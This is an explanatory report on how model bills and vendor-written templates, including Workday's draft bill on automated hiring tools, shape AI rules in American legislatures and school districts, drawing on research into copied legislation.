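# How vendor-written policy templates shape AI governance in public institutions

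## What a policy template is and how it can steer a decision

A policy template is a ready-made text, such as a bill, school policy, agency manual or checklist, that a public body can adopt or adapt as its own rule. American governments used such texts long before lawmakers took up artificial intelligence. They turned to them again after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when legislatures, school districts and agencies all needed rules for the same new products at about the same time. Some drafters have no commercial stake in those products, but others are vendors, companies that sell or supply AI products that the rule would cover or the institution might buy. For example, Workday, which sells human-resources software, wrote a bill about the use of such software in hiring.

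A model bill is a policy template written for introduction in several legislatures. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared the texts of 1,804 state and federal AI bills and found one in Congress, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, that closely follows a model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a template from Alabama's education department that school districts fill in, with a placeholder for the district's name. Wyoming's education department took wording for its own guidance directly from TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative on AI in schools. Such guidance is not legally binding, but schools often follow it as if it were.

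Policy diffusion is the wider process in which one government's policies influence another's, as defined in *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017). For example, Wisconsin's education department labelled part of its AI guidance "borrowed from" Washington State.

### Why public bodies start from someone else's text

Most bodies that write rules have few people to write them. In the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on "Copycat Legislation," from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* (2022), the editor Michael Squires gave the usual explanation for copied bills, that many state legislatures are part-time with little staff, and their members want something to point to when they run for re-election. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) found that legislatures with fewer resources copied more. It used a technique that also detects plagiarism to score nearly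 400 bill texts for overlap with the laws of earlier adopters, covering 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014. The likeliest cause was a lack of money for staff, though the evidence for this was not conclusive.

In reporting published by the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, Mississippi state senator Michael Watson described how he drafts bills. Knowing that boilerplate exists in other states, he tells the legislature's attorneys which issues he wants to cover. "Let's pull in the good pieces and put some legislation together," he said.

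With AI, agencies are short of expertise as well as staff. They often have to ask the regulated industry how a new technology works before they can regulate it, which Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, counts among the reasons to pass fewer technology laws. Some legislatures also have little time because they meet for only a few months every two years. Schools are late because pupils started using AI before policies were in place. Memon and colleagues cite 2026 surveys in which 70% of teenagers reported using AI for schoolwork, while only 18% of educators had received formal guidance from administrators. Many officials also want rules that resemble their neighbours'. Debbie Lesko, who sponsored many copied bills as an Arizona legislator, valued model bills because they let lawmakers see what other states were doing and edit a text "instead of reinventing the wheel".

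How much this explains is open to dispute. In *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures*, Hansen and Jansa (2020) examined 18 policies and found that poorly resourced legislatures rewrote the complex ones about as much as rich legislatures did. AI bills tend to be long and technical, so having few staff may matter less for them than for simple bills. Researchers also disagree about where borrowed text comes from. In a 2015 piece for the London School of Economics (LSE), one team reported that on two issues state lawmakers had drawn on interest groups' models rather than on other states' experiments. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2022), a larger study, examined more than 2,400 state bills that challenged national policies and found that lawmakers more often drafted their own text or borrowed from another state than used a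 model bill. Model bills are therefore one source among several, even though copies of them reached legislatures more than 10,000 times in eight years.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) points out that lobbyists spend most of their time on lawmakers who already agree with them. This doesn't fit either of political scientists' two long-standing explanations of lobbying, that lobbyists buy votes, usually with campaign money, or that they persuade undecided lawmakers with information. Vote buying also doesn't explain why the typical contribution from a political action committee is well under $1,000, which is very little for a vote, or why public-interest groups with no money to give still get meetings.

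Their alternative assumes that a legislator cares about many issues but has a fixed amount of staff time, so working on one issue leaves less time for others. Economists draw this tradeoff as a budget line, and the legislator chooses the point on it that she likes best. Bribery and persuasion would act on her preferences, while a subsidy moves the line. If a lobbyist writes a speech that she had already decided to give, the whole line shifts outward, and she may well spend most of the saved hours on something else. Hall and Deardorff think a matching grant is the better comparison. The lobbyist's help is worth more when the legislator puts more effort into the shared issue, so the line tilts toward that issue.

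A hypothetical example shows why a template fits the model. Suppose an office has 100 staff hours, and drafting a bill on school chatbots takes 80 of them from scratch but only 20 from a template, while a bill on school buses takes as long as it always did. With the template, the legislator is much more likely to sponsor the chatbot bill, though nobody has changed her views. She must still contribute the 20 hours and her name, which is the matching part of the model.

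Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, applied this reasoning to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association in which companies and mostly Republican state lawmakers draft model bills together. He combined leaked ALEC documents with a survey of legislators, both from 1995. ALEC's bills were more likely to become law where legislators spent less time on legislation, had fewer resources, and saw business as their constituency. The evidence covers one organisation in one year, but it fits the subsidy theory's prediction that help has the most effect on allies who are short of it.

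Hall and Deardorff's theory fits AI templates imperfectly for two reasons. It assumes that legislators know what a group wants because groups testify and publish in the open, but a school board that receives a text third-hand, without its author's name, does not know what the author wants. It also assumes that the lawmaker and the lobbyist share a goal, but a lawmaker can agree with a vendor that the state needs a chatbot law without having any view on what the word "chatbot" should cover. The subsidy explains why the lawmaker introduces the bill, and the vendor's details come with it.

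### How a policy spreads

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguished four ways policies spread between governments, using antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. A city learns when it adopts a policy because the policy worked elsewhere. It competes when it considers how neighbours' rules will affect its economy, for example when restaurants fear losing smokers to the next town. It imitates when it copies a bigger city to be like that city, whatever the results. Finally, a higher government may coerce it, most directly through preemption, in which a higher government's law blocks the laws of lower ones. The tobacco industry pursued state preemption as a strategy against strict local rules.

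Smaller cities were more likely to imitate a larger neighbor. When the nearest bigger city had already adopted a restriction, the odds that a city of 50,000 would follow rose by 59%, compared with 34% for a city of 500,000. The effect disappeared at about 1.2 million people. Larger cities learned more from others' experience. Shipan and Volden concluded that small cities that copy may end up with policies that suit their residents poorly.

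Templates complicate this picture because fifty governments can adopt the same sentence without any of them having looked at another's policy. Memon and colleagues found signs of this in state school guidance. States in the same region shared no more of their sources than distant states did, and the shared sources were mostly federal laws and a few national nonprofits. Governments that seem to have imitated their neighbours may instead have copied from the same drafter. Templates weaken learning more than the other mechanisms, because a template written before anyone has tried the rule provides no evidence about whether it works.

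### Five places where a template steers

A body that adopts a template can change any of its wording, but only if it notices which words matter. Hansen and colleagues base their analysis on the assumption that legislators first decide whether they want a policy and only then how much text to borrow, with most members supporting or opposing the general idea whatever the wording. They also report a case that fits this assumption, in which Missouri's legislature passed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute. The error came from an ALEC model bill and remained until the governor vetoed the legislation.

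Suppose a school district plans to buy a chatbot that answers homework questions, and its policy committee starts with a template. The clauses in italics below are invented.

The committee comes to the definitions first, one of which reads, *"AI system" means software that makes a final decision about a student.* A homework chatbot makes no such decision, so the district could buy one without triggering any of the policy's other requirements, however strict they look. Definitions are hard to check because they depend on one another. Pham and colleagues note that a single bill may contain several dozen, and in the AI Civil Rights Act they found three that refer to each other in a circle. Such a loop can be harmless or can create a loophole. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), which tracked 210 bills in 42 states, lists uncertainty over definitions as a core challenge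 for state lawmakers. In an older example, Indiana's religious freedom act borrowed a provision that counted corporations as people, which, combined with another borrowed provision, gave businesses room to discriminate against gay and transgender customers. Lawmakers had to amend the act soon after passage.

A template also sets duties, as in the clause *The supplier shall complete an impact assessment of the chatbot each year and keep a copy on file.* An impact assessment is a company's own written review of its system's risks, whereas an audit is done by an outside party. The clause would satisfy a committee that wanted "some kind of annual review", but the supplier would be reviewing its own system, and nobody at the school would have to see the result. The template's wording also affects who is responsible for a duty, sometimes by naming no one. Alabama's text has a space for the names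 and roles of the people responsible for reducing each risk. Oklahoma's guidance assigns the work to "District Technology Teams" and, as Memon and colleagues observe, does not specify which jobs are accountable.

Exemptions can undo a good definition. Suppose a district's policy says, *This policy does not apply to features included in software that the district already licenses.* Lawyers call this a carve-out, a clause that exempts a product, company or use that the rule would otherwise cover. This one has an innocent purpose, which is to spare minor features such as spell-checkers from committee review. But if an update adds a chatbot to the district's existing email and documents package, the chatbot enters every classroom without review, while a rival that sells only chatbots must go through the full procedure. A carve-out can therefore favour one vendor over another, as well as vendors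 over schools.

Enforcement matters most in statutes, because a school board's own policy does not generally give anyone a right to sue. A state law on school chatbots might include this clause: *Only the attorney general may enforce this Act, after allowing the supplier 60 days to correct the fault.* A family whose child's conversations leaked would then have to persuade a busy attorney general's office to take the case. If the law instead gave people a private right of action, the family could sue under it themselves, even if every other line were identical. State drafters are choosing both approaches, and Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) refers insurers to laws from 2025 that created new private rights of action over alleged harm from AI.

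An option that the template omits is the hardest thing for the committee to spot, because the committee has to think of it unprompted. For example, a template might say, "Before buying a chatbot, the district shall compare at least two products on price, privacy and reading level." A careful committee might improve this sensible clause by adding accuracy to the list, but the clause contains no step at which the district asks whether it needs a chatbot, should wait a year, or should limit the purchase to teachers. Hertel-Fernandez describes a line of scholarship that treats control over what gets discussed as a form of business power in its own right. But an omission need not be deliberate. Memon and colleagues found that 86% of state documents tie AI to preparing students for work, often in urgent terms that can make its use look inevitable. They attribute the pattern less to corporate influence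 than to agencies' reliance on outside groups for knowledge. Either way, the effect on the district is the same.

### The case for using templates

Templates can still be useful. A district with no lawyer and no technical staff may have to choose between a borrowed policy and none, and Ohio's model policy, which schools can put into effect directly, is among the more practical documents in the survey by Memon and colleagues. Good drafting takes specialised skill, so it makes little sense for hundreds of districts to pay for it separately. A drafter who has seen a rule fail elsewhere can also save them all from the same mistake.

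Consistent wording across states is also useful. The National Press Foundation points out that seat-belt laws are nearly identical in many states, and that most opioid bills share a standard definition of opioids. A company will spend less on lawyers if forty states share one definition of an AI system than if each state has its own, and so will a school district that reads the company's contract. Groups outside industry also write templates. The largest source of copied bills in the Center for Public Integrity's reporting was the Council of State Governments, a nonpartisan body that advises states.

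Copying makes a policy measurably but modestly less effective. In Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022), Joshua Jansa, who co-wrote *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, said it reduces a policy's success by about 12%, based on work that drew on organ donor registrations. He added that having the policy at all gets a state "most of the way there". That comparison supports adopting a decent template over doing nothing, but it does not apply to a template whose author would rather the rule did little.

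### Three levels of authorship

It therefore matters whether a single vendor, an association with vendors among its members, or a public-interest group wrote the text. Workday's bill has one author with an obvious interest, so a reader can at least discount for it. The Lawyers' Committee also has an agenda, and a legislature that copies its bill adopts the group's choices about scope and enforcement, but the committee does not sell the systems that the bill would regulate.

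It is harder to tell who wrote a template when it comes from an association. ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* offers model policies that it says members of its technology task force "developed and vetted". Companies pay to join such task forces, where, according to the Center for Public Integrity, their votes count as much as those of elected lawmakers. ALEC replies that only legislators can propose a model and that a board made up solely of legislators has the final say. Both statements can be true, but a lawmaker reading the finished text still cannot tell which member wrote a given sentence. Hertel-Fernandez quotes ALEC's policy director as saying that outside sources, companies and lawyers write most of the bills.

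A vendor-backed template is one written by an association or coalition that vendors fund or belong to. Some templates are hard to classify. TeachAI, whose wording Wyoming used, is a nonprofit initiative, but Code.org, a nonprofit that helped launch it, receives funding from large technology companies.

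## Copied bills in state legislatures before AI

Most of the systematic evidence on model bills predates the AI bills. The largest count comes from a two-year investigation that USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published in 2019. Its data end in October 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so it provides a baseline for how much state lawmakers copied and from whom on subjects such as asbestos, abortion and used cars.

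Many groups keep their model bills private, so a dozen statehouse reporters searched interest groups' websites and old news coverage, questioned lobbyists and lawmakers, and collected more than 2,100 texts. Software then compared these with nearly one million bills from Congress and all 50 states, and scored each pair from 0 to 100 for shared strings of words. The team counted a bill as a copy only if it scored at least 80, according to the Center for Public Integrity's notes on the method. By that standard, lawmakers introduced at least 10,000 copies in eight years, about one in every hundred bills. More than 2,100 of the copies became law.

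### Who wrote the copies and where they passed

Industry groups wrote more than half of the copied bills that became law. Vakil (2019), in *Industry and conservative special interest groups run wild in Virginia*, reports 1,151 from industry, 811 from conservative groups and 142 from liberal ones. Industry bills also seem to have passed more often. Lawmakers introduced more than 4,000 of them, so roughly a quarter became law, compared with about a fifth of all copied bills.

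These labels are rough. The reporters gave each bill one label, based on the mission of the group behind it, but a conservative group such as ALEC often writes bills that benefit companies. The three figures also add up to almost exactly the total, which leaves no room for neutral drafters, although they wrote many copies. *Mississippi leads nation in filing legislation that other people wrote* (Bologna, 2019) reports that the nonpartisan Council of State Governments was the source of 16 of the 57 copies that became law in Mississippi. Some of the bills labeled "industry" or "conservative" probably came from neutral groups.

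A company can also start a bill that reaches lawmakers under another organization's name. "Right to Try" laws, which let terminally ill patients take experimental drugs without the approval of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), passed in 41 states before Congress enacted a version in 2018. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank in Arizona, wrote the model bill. Its former president said that Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a for-profit chain, had come to the institute for help, and that the chain and the institute paid for focus groups to test the name. Patients could already ask the FDA for such drugs, and it approved more than 90% of requests. By 2019, a medical ethicist at New York University had heard of two people who had used the new laws. The institute cited the same two people and a Texas doctor who had run a trial with 200 patients.

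States rank very differently by the number of copied bills they introduced and the number they passed. Mississippi lawmakers introduced 744 copies, 200 more than those of any other state, but passed only about 8% of them. Unlike at least 13 other states, Mississippi doesn't limit how many bills a member may file, which may explain much of its lead. Illinois passed the most copies, followed by Arizona and Oklahoma (Hermes, 2019, *Okla. Legislature Ranks Among Worst For Using Copy-Paste Bills*). Virginia came fourth, with nearly 100.

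The Star Tribune used the same data and found that more than 11% of 279 copied bills in Minnesota became law, compared with about 3% of all bills. This doesn't show that copying helped them pass, because some were budget measures that contained a model bill's wording among many other provisions, and sponsors may prefer to copy bills that have already done well elsewhere.

### A used-car bill, from the dealers to the statute book

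Federal law bars dealers from selling new cars with an open safety recall, but it doesn't cover most used cars. Dealers who sell recalled used cars still risk lawsuits under state consumer laws. That risk grew after 2014, when General Motors recalled more than 2.7 million cars over faulty ignition switches that have caused more than 120 deaths.

The dealers responded with a model bill, which the Center for Public Integrity traced from state to state. Automotive Trade Association Executives wrote the bill. The group is based in Washington and made up of executives from regional dealer associations. The bill would have required manufacturers to pay dealers for holding recalled cars until repairs were possible. Dealers would have had to tell customers about open recalls, but not to fix the cars before selling them.

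Lawmakers in at least 11 states introduced versions of the model bill, usually presenting them as safety measures. California's was the Consumer Automotive Recall Safety Act, but the version that eventually passed doesn't address the sale of recalled used cars. Virginia kept the payments from manufacturers but dropped the disclosure clause. In Pennsylvania, the sponsor worked from the model with the state's dealers, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously in 2018.

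In Tennessee, the dealers' text competed with a stronger proposal. Lara Gass, a 27-year-old law student, died in 2014 when the ignition switch failed in her Saturn, which General Motors had recalled weeks earlier. Her parents asked their legislator, Mark Green, to ban the sale of recalled used cars. Green also consulted the head of the state's dealer association, and the resulting bill required only disclosure of recalls. The parents didn't want their daughter's name on it, and Green withdrew the bill.

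The next year he and a House colleague, Rick Staples, introduced an actual ban, which stalled. At the end of the session, Staples helped the dealers attach their own text to an unrelated bill about rickshaws. The bill passed quickly, and in May 2017 Tennessee became the first state to enact the dealers' disclosure rule. Parts of the bill match California's 2015 bill word for word.

Under the Tennessee law, a dealer may sell a recalled used car if the buyer signs a form acknowledging the recall. The exceptions are "do-not-drive" recalls and stop-sale orders, which are rare. Staples defended the law by saying the only alternative was the status quo, in which nothing dealt with these recalls.

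Dealers objected that recall parts can take months to arrive and that, under a ban, a dealer with 20 cars might be unable to sell any of them. Their national association, NADA, made a similar case against a federal ban in *Grounding All Recalled Used Vehicles Devalues Consumer Trade-ins*, arguing that some recalls concern things as minor as a peeling sticker and that a ban would push recalled cars into private sales. Rosemary Shahan, a consumer advocate, answered that dealers can bury the disclosure in a stack of papers after the customer has chosen a car and agreed on a price. The law also lets dealers argue in court that selling the car was legal.

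The reporting has no figures on whether the law changed how many people drove unrepaired cars, so its effect on safety is unknown. But legislators could vote for the model bill, which didn't include the ban the Gasses wanted, and say they had acted on recalls.

The practical effect is clearer for a 2011 Wisconsin law that rewrote the state's rules on injury lawsuits and, as Hertel-Fernandez notes, drew heavily on ALEC models. Wisconsin Watch's *Law conceals records of abuse neglect in nursing homes* (2013) reported that the law bars state records of nursing home abuse and neglect from being used in court.

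### What the count missed

The figure of 10,000 copied bills is a minimum. The software looked for matching words, so it missed bills that reworded a model's ideas. Virginia's used-car bill is a likely example. The lawyer for the state's dealers said she drafted it independently of the national model, yet it contained the same two provisions. The list of models was also incomplete, and the team estimated that another 10,000 bills scoring below the cutoff of 80 were probably copies.

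The Center for Public Integrity ran a parallel analysis that compared bills with one another instead of with known models. It found tens of thousands with identical phrases, but the reporters traced only dozens of these to their origin. The analysis found wording on industrial hemp alone in more than 300 bills across all 50 states.

In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin tried to count borrowed ideas as well as borrowed wording. They estimated that between 1995 and 2013 lawmakers derived 10,370 bills from nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals, and that 1,573 of these bills became law. That is about 550 bills a year from one organisation, compared with about 1,250 a year from all groups in the newspapers' count.

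The count can also make individual lawmakers look more involved than they were. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, led the country with 72 model bills, but he was the main sponsor of only one, a workplace smoking ban from a liberal group. House members in Pennsylvania sign on to each other's bills after reading a short memo that doesn't include the bill's text or the author's name. When reporters showed Murt the list, he said he would reconsider two of the bills.

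### Which legislators copy

Political scientists have studied why some legislators copy more than others with smaller samples. Hertel-Fernandez used ALEC records that list 231 enactments in 1995, with data for 49 states. The median state had passed three. His model predicts that a state would pass about 14 ALEC bills if its legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy, and about two if they spent the largest share. It predicts eight for the most conservative legislature and three for the most liberal.

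He also examined 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Slightly more than half had sponsored at least one ALEC bill, including about 36% of non-Republicans. On average, ALEC models accounted for 15% of the bills a member sponsored, but the median was 3%, so a minority of members did most of the copying.

Hertel-Fernandez used committee leadership as a measure of resources, because committee chairs usually have staff. Members with no leadership post took about 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for members with three or more posts. The gap was wider among the most conservative members, at 35% compared with 10%, and he found no detectable difference among the most liberal members.

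Hertel-Fernandez (2016), in *Whose Bills?*, widened the subject to two of ALEC's allies, the State Policy Network and Americans for Prosperity, and he continued that work in his book *State Capture*. Matt Grossmann was more sceptical in *Red State Blues*, finding that Republicans' large gains in the states did not transform the size or scope of state government. These findings can both hold, since an organisation can get many bills passed without changing what states do overall.

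*How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) examines whether states copy from interest groups or from each other. Jansa and Garrett collected every state law limiting insurance coverage for abortion and every "stand your ground" law, which widens the right to use deadly force in self-defence. Americans United for Life had written a model for the first kind of law, and ALEC had written one for the second. When Jansa and Garrett linked each law to the text it most resembled, the interest group's model was at the centre of the network on both subjects.

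Oklahoma's stand-your-ground law scored 0.948 for similarity to ALEC's model, where 1 means that the two texts use the same words equally often. But ALEC wrote that model after Florida passed a similar law, so in this case the group was passing one state's law on to others. The sample also covers only two subjects, both backed by well-organised campaigns. The larger study of bills that challenged national policies found less reliance on models.

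Across the 12 policies they studied, Hansen and colleagues found that the existence of a model bill raised the overlap between a new law and the most similar earlier one by about nine points out of 100. The legislature's professionalism, which political scientists judge by session length, pay and staff size, mattered more. A law from California, the most professional legislature, would overlap with earlier laws by about 21 points less than one from New Hampshire, the least professional. With a different index of professionalism, the gap was 14 points.

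Oklahoma's stand-your-ground law is only 12 points short of an exact match with Florida's, but the difference includes new protection for people who use deadly force at work.

### Does a shortage of staff cause copying?

All of these results are correlations. Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that he had no case in which a legislature's resources changed for reasons unrelated to its politics, so he can't show that the same legislators would have passed fewer ALEC bills with more help. He relied on testimony to support a causal explanation. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon representative, called ALEC "a great resource" for someone whose staff consisted of his wife, working half-time, and one part-time aide. Such testimony makes the explanation believable, but it can't establish how much of the copying a larger staff would prevent.

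Hertel-Fernandez controls for conservative politics, the obvious alternative explanation, but ALEC's own recruiting is harder to rule out. Legislators paid dues of $50 a year, while companies paid $7,000 to $25,000 and often covered lawmakers' travel to meetings. Hertel-Fernandez told the newspapers that ALEC approaches legislators when they are first elected and builds relationships with them at events every year. New legislators rarely lead committees, so the gap between 17% and 7% may partly reflect whom ALEC recruited.

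Well-staffed states would also look more independent in 1995 than they were if they had passed ALEC's bills earlier. Hertel-Fernandez replies that ALEC produces new models every year and that the same states tended to lead in other years. States' totals in 1995 and 2009 were moderately correlated (0.43).

Some evidence points the other way. Jansa and Garrett cite research by Mary Kroeger finding that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills. Illinois's legislature, which Hansen and colleagues describe as fairly professional, passed more copied bills than any other state's in the 2019 data. In 1995, Illinois, California and New York were among the leaders in introducing ALEC bills, though California and New York were near the bottom for passing them.

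Part of this conflict comes from treating introducing, passing and rewriting a bill as one behaviour. A large staff can help a member file more bills of every kind, including copies, but it can also help colleagues find the problems in a copied bill and then change or reject it. Illinois still doesn't fit this explanation well, although its total is a raw count that isn't adjusted for how many laws the state passes.

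Hansen and colleagues also tested the staffing explanation by putting session length, pay and staff spending into one model, and only staff spending still predicted copying. Each additional $100,000 in staff spending per legislator was associated with about four points less overlap. In a check that relaxed the model's statistical assumptions, the estimate was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

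Professional legislatures copied less both on the six policies in the sample that had a model bill and on the six that didn't. So low capacity seems to go with copying in general, whether the text comes from a lobby or from another state. Whether the copying favours business then depends on who has a usable text ready, and in 1995 no labour or liberal group operated on a scale close to ALEC's.

Low capacity probably does contribute to copying, at least for simpler bills, but none of these studies pins down how much.

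### How lawmakers defend copying, and what critics answer

The newspapers interviewed more than 50 sponsors of model bills, and almost all either defended copying or had no opinion on it. Half knew they had sponsored a model bill. Another 20 didn't know where their bill came from or said they had written at least part of it, and five insisted they had written bills that matched a model nearly word for word.

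The sponsors' main argument for copying bills, besides saving time, was uniformity. A scheme that lets doctors work across state lines, for example, functions only if several states pass matching laws. Others told the Center for Public Integrity that outside groups have time to study what a bill would do, while part-time legislators don't. John Lesch, a Minnesota Democrat whose copied bills mostly concerned data privacy and government surveillance, told the Star Tribune that courts had struck down several of his bills, so he preferred wording that other states had already tested.

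Critics answer that a text that works in one state can cause problems in another. In 2015 both chambers of Mississippi's legislature passed a bill, identical to ones in New Jersey and South Carolina, that would have made the state cut financial ties with companies that had certain investments in Iran. An affiliate of Toyota had bought Iranian oil under a legal exemption, and Toyota had received nearly $300 million in state incentives for a plant near Tupelo. Lawmakers let the bill die once they realised the connection.

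A 2008 Mississippi law was a costlier example. It was one of several similar laws that the energy industry promoted, mainly in the South, and it let utilities raise customers' current rates to pay for future power plants. The cost of one "clean coal" plant, in Kemper County, more than doubled to $7.5 billion, and the plant ended up burning only natural gas. In 2015 regulators approved a 15% rate increase to recover $840 million. The copied law put customers' money at risk, although the copying didn't cause the overrun.

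The other objection is that legislators often don't know whose interests a witness represents. ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act requires people with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, to seek money from a compensation trust before they can sue a company. That can take months, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. The lawyer Mark Behrens testified for the bill as an expert in at least 13 states. He also co-chaired ALEC's civil justice task force and was a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce. Jerry Sonnenberg, who sponsored the bill in Colorado and called Behrens to testify, said he hadn't known about Behrens's tie to the Chamber. Colorado rejected the bill twice, but 12 other states passed it.

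Some critics want sponsors to disclose who wrote their bills, though an Oklahoma proposal to require this never got a hearing. Melissa Hortman, then speaker of the Minnesota House, accepted model bills in principle and thought her state should borrow good solutions from others. But she was concerned about whether people understood who was writing a bill and what the writer would get out of it.

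## Workday's model bill on automated hiring decisions

State lawmakers took up AI just after data-privacy laws had spread from state to state. Amazon had helped write privacy legislation that became a model for several legislatures, according to *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, a March 2024 investigation by The Record, from Recorded Future News. Connecticut passed a version that suited the industry, and many other states copied it, partly because its lead sponsor, state senator James Maroney, ran a working group in which legislators from different states tried to make their bills match.

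By early 2024 Maroney was also running the group for AI bills. A vendor that persuades such a group can reach many state legislatures in one meeting, and on March 1 a Workday executive presented the company's ideas to Maroney's group. More than half of the Fortune 500 use Workday's software. The company processes nearly one in four American job applications, as Laufer (2024) told state legislators on its behalf in *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level*.

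Workday also lobbied states one by one. In October 2023 Chandler Morse, its vice president for corporate affairs, told Maryland lawmakers that he was in "active" discussions in at least five state capitals. He urged them to settle on a common model so that the regulatory strategy "doesn't collapse under its own weight". In December another Workday lobbyist testified in Washington State alongside executives from Microsoft and Salesforce.

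### The draft and six similar bills

Recorded Future News obtained a confidential draft bill that Workday had written and that had reached lawmakers and their aides in several states. Central parts of it closely resembled AI bills that legislators introduced in early 2024 in New York and Washington (January 8), Rhode Island and Connecticut (February 7), Illinois (February 8) and California (February 15).

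The sponsors who discussed Workday's role were open about it. Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill, and key language in Connecticut's bill matched it almost word for word. Clyde Shavers, who sponsored the Washington bill, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies, and had also spoken to the California sponsor, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. He wanted to spare companies from conflicting state rules. Bauer-Kahan announced her bill, AB 2930, in a press release, *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Bill to Eliminate Bias in AI Decision-making* (2024). In it, Morse said of the bill that Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

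Workday's link to the bills in Illinois and Rhode Island is weaker. The company said it hadn't lobbied on AI governance in either state, so the bills' sponsors may have taken the wording from another legislature.

### How much the software has to decide

The bills cover "automated decision tools", meaning software that uses AI to make or shape consequential decisions, which are those with a large effect on someone's life, such as hiring, housing or credit. The most contested point is how much the software must shape a decision before the rules apply.

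The Workday draft covered only tools that a company "specifically developed and marketed", or specifically modified, to be "the controlling factor" in such a decision. All six bills contained this line with slight differences. California's used "a controlling factor", which allows a decision to have more than one.

The main alternative to "controlling factor" is "substantial factor", and AB 2930 allows a direct comparison because it used both in turn. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) analyzes the April 2024 version, which still had "controlling factor". The June version had "substantial factor", defined as any element of a decision-making process that is "capable of altering the outcome", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024).

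Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for one job. Its software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 and chooses someone. Both versions of the bill exempt small employers unless the tool affects more than 999 people in a year, so this employer wouldn't be exempt even if it were small.

Under the April version, the employer can argue that the recruiter controlled the decision, because she read 50 applications and was free to reject them all. That argument is fair for those 50, but the ranking alone eliminated the other 950 applicants, whose applications nobody read. The clause doesn't specify which group determines whether the recruiter controlled the decision.

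The definition also depends more on what the vendor built and marketed the tool to do than on what the employer did with it. A vendor that advertises its rankings as suggestions for recruiters could argue that the law covers none of its customers, including those whose recruiters never read past the first page of rankings.

If that argument succeeds, the employer has no obligations to the applicants under the bill. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, pointed out that the employer wouldn't have to tell people it was using an AI tool. Older discrimination laws would still apply, but an applicant ranked 700th would have no particular reason to suspect that software was involved.

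Under the June version, the employer's argument fails because the ranking can alter the outcome. If the software had ranked that applicant 30th instead of 700th, the recruiter would have read the application. Lawmakers had also removed the reference to marketing from the definition. The table shows what the employer would owe in each case.

| | April 2024, if the recruiter controls the decision | April 2024, if the ranking is a controlling factor | June 2024, "substantial factor" |
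|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | None | Every year | Every year, and normally before first use |
| Notice to applicants | None | That a tool is in use, with relevant information | Also the traits it measures and a summary of the latest assessment |
| Explanation of the result | None | None | The main factors, the tool's role and a chance to correct wrong data |
| A way to avoid the software | None | On request, if technically feasible | On request, if the software alone decided and it is technically feasible |
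| Discrimination | No duty under the bill | No use of a discriminatory tool | No use until the employer has reduced any risk that its assessment finds |

The June version also had gaps. An employer that used the tool unmodified and as the vendor intended could rely on the vendor's assessment before first use. The right to avoid the software applied only when software alone had made the decision, so an employer could again point to the recruiter's involvement.

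Workday had argued for the narrower test in its 2023 policy paper, *Towards Trusted Innovation*. It said a tool that replaces human decisions is riskier than one that informs them, because it can make far more decisions, faster and without human judgment. It also said that when an informed person stays in the loop, that person remains accountable for the result. A company spokesperson repeated the point to The Record.

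The distinction makes sense when a recruiter reads all 1,000 applications with a score next to each, but much less sense when the score determines which applications she reads. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights advocacy group, said the clause "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". He and other critics argued that no company would admit to using software as a controlling factor if nobody independent could check.

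That may overstate the problem for tools that decide alone, but Workday's products would probably have fallen outside the definition. In ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, a spokesperson said the company's recruiting tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. If a court accepted that description, neither Workday nor its customers would have any obligations for those tools under the bill the company was promoting.

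A broad test has drawbacks too. Many pieces of software that touch an application could alter its outcome, so an employer might have to assess and explain tools that hardly matter. Critics of "substantial factor" can fairly ask which tools it would exclude.

### Who checks the software, and who can sue

The Workday draft and the bills that resembled it relied on impact assessments instead of independent audits. Scherer objected that companies assessing tools they make or use have a conflict of interest, because they have reasons to find those tools fair.

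Workday called audits promising in the medium and long term but "premature" as a requirement. Its paper argued that auditors had no agreed technical standards to audit against and no binding professional standards, and cited a letter from 23 attorneys general who wanted such standards developed. By contrast, companies already knew impact assessments from European data-protection law and several state privacy laws.

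The lack of standards doesn't explain why assessments should stay inside the company, though it was a reasonable argument in 2023 against making audits compulsory at once. The March 2023 text of Bauer-Kahan's earlier bill, AB 331 (California Legislature, *Automated decision tools*, 2023), required companies to send each assessment to the state's Civil Rights Department within 60 days of completing it or risk a fine of up to $10,000. The April 2024 version of AB 2930 required them to hand over assessments only when the department asked. The June version moved the power to request assessments to the state's privacy agency, gave companies 30 days to respond and exempted the assessments from public-records requests.

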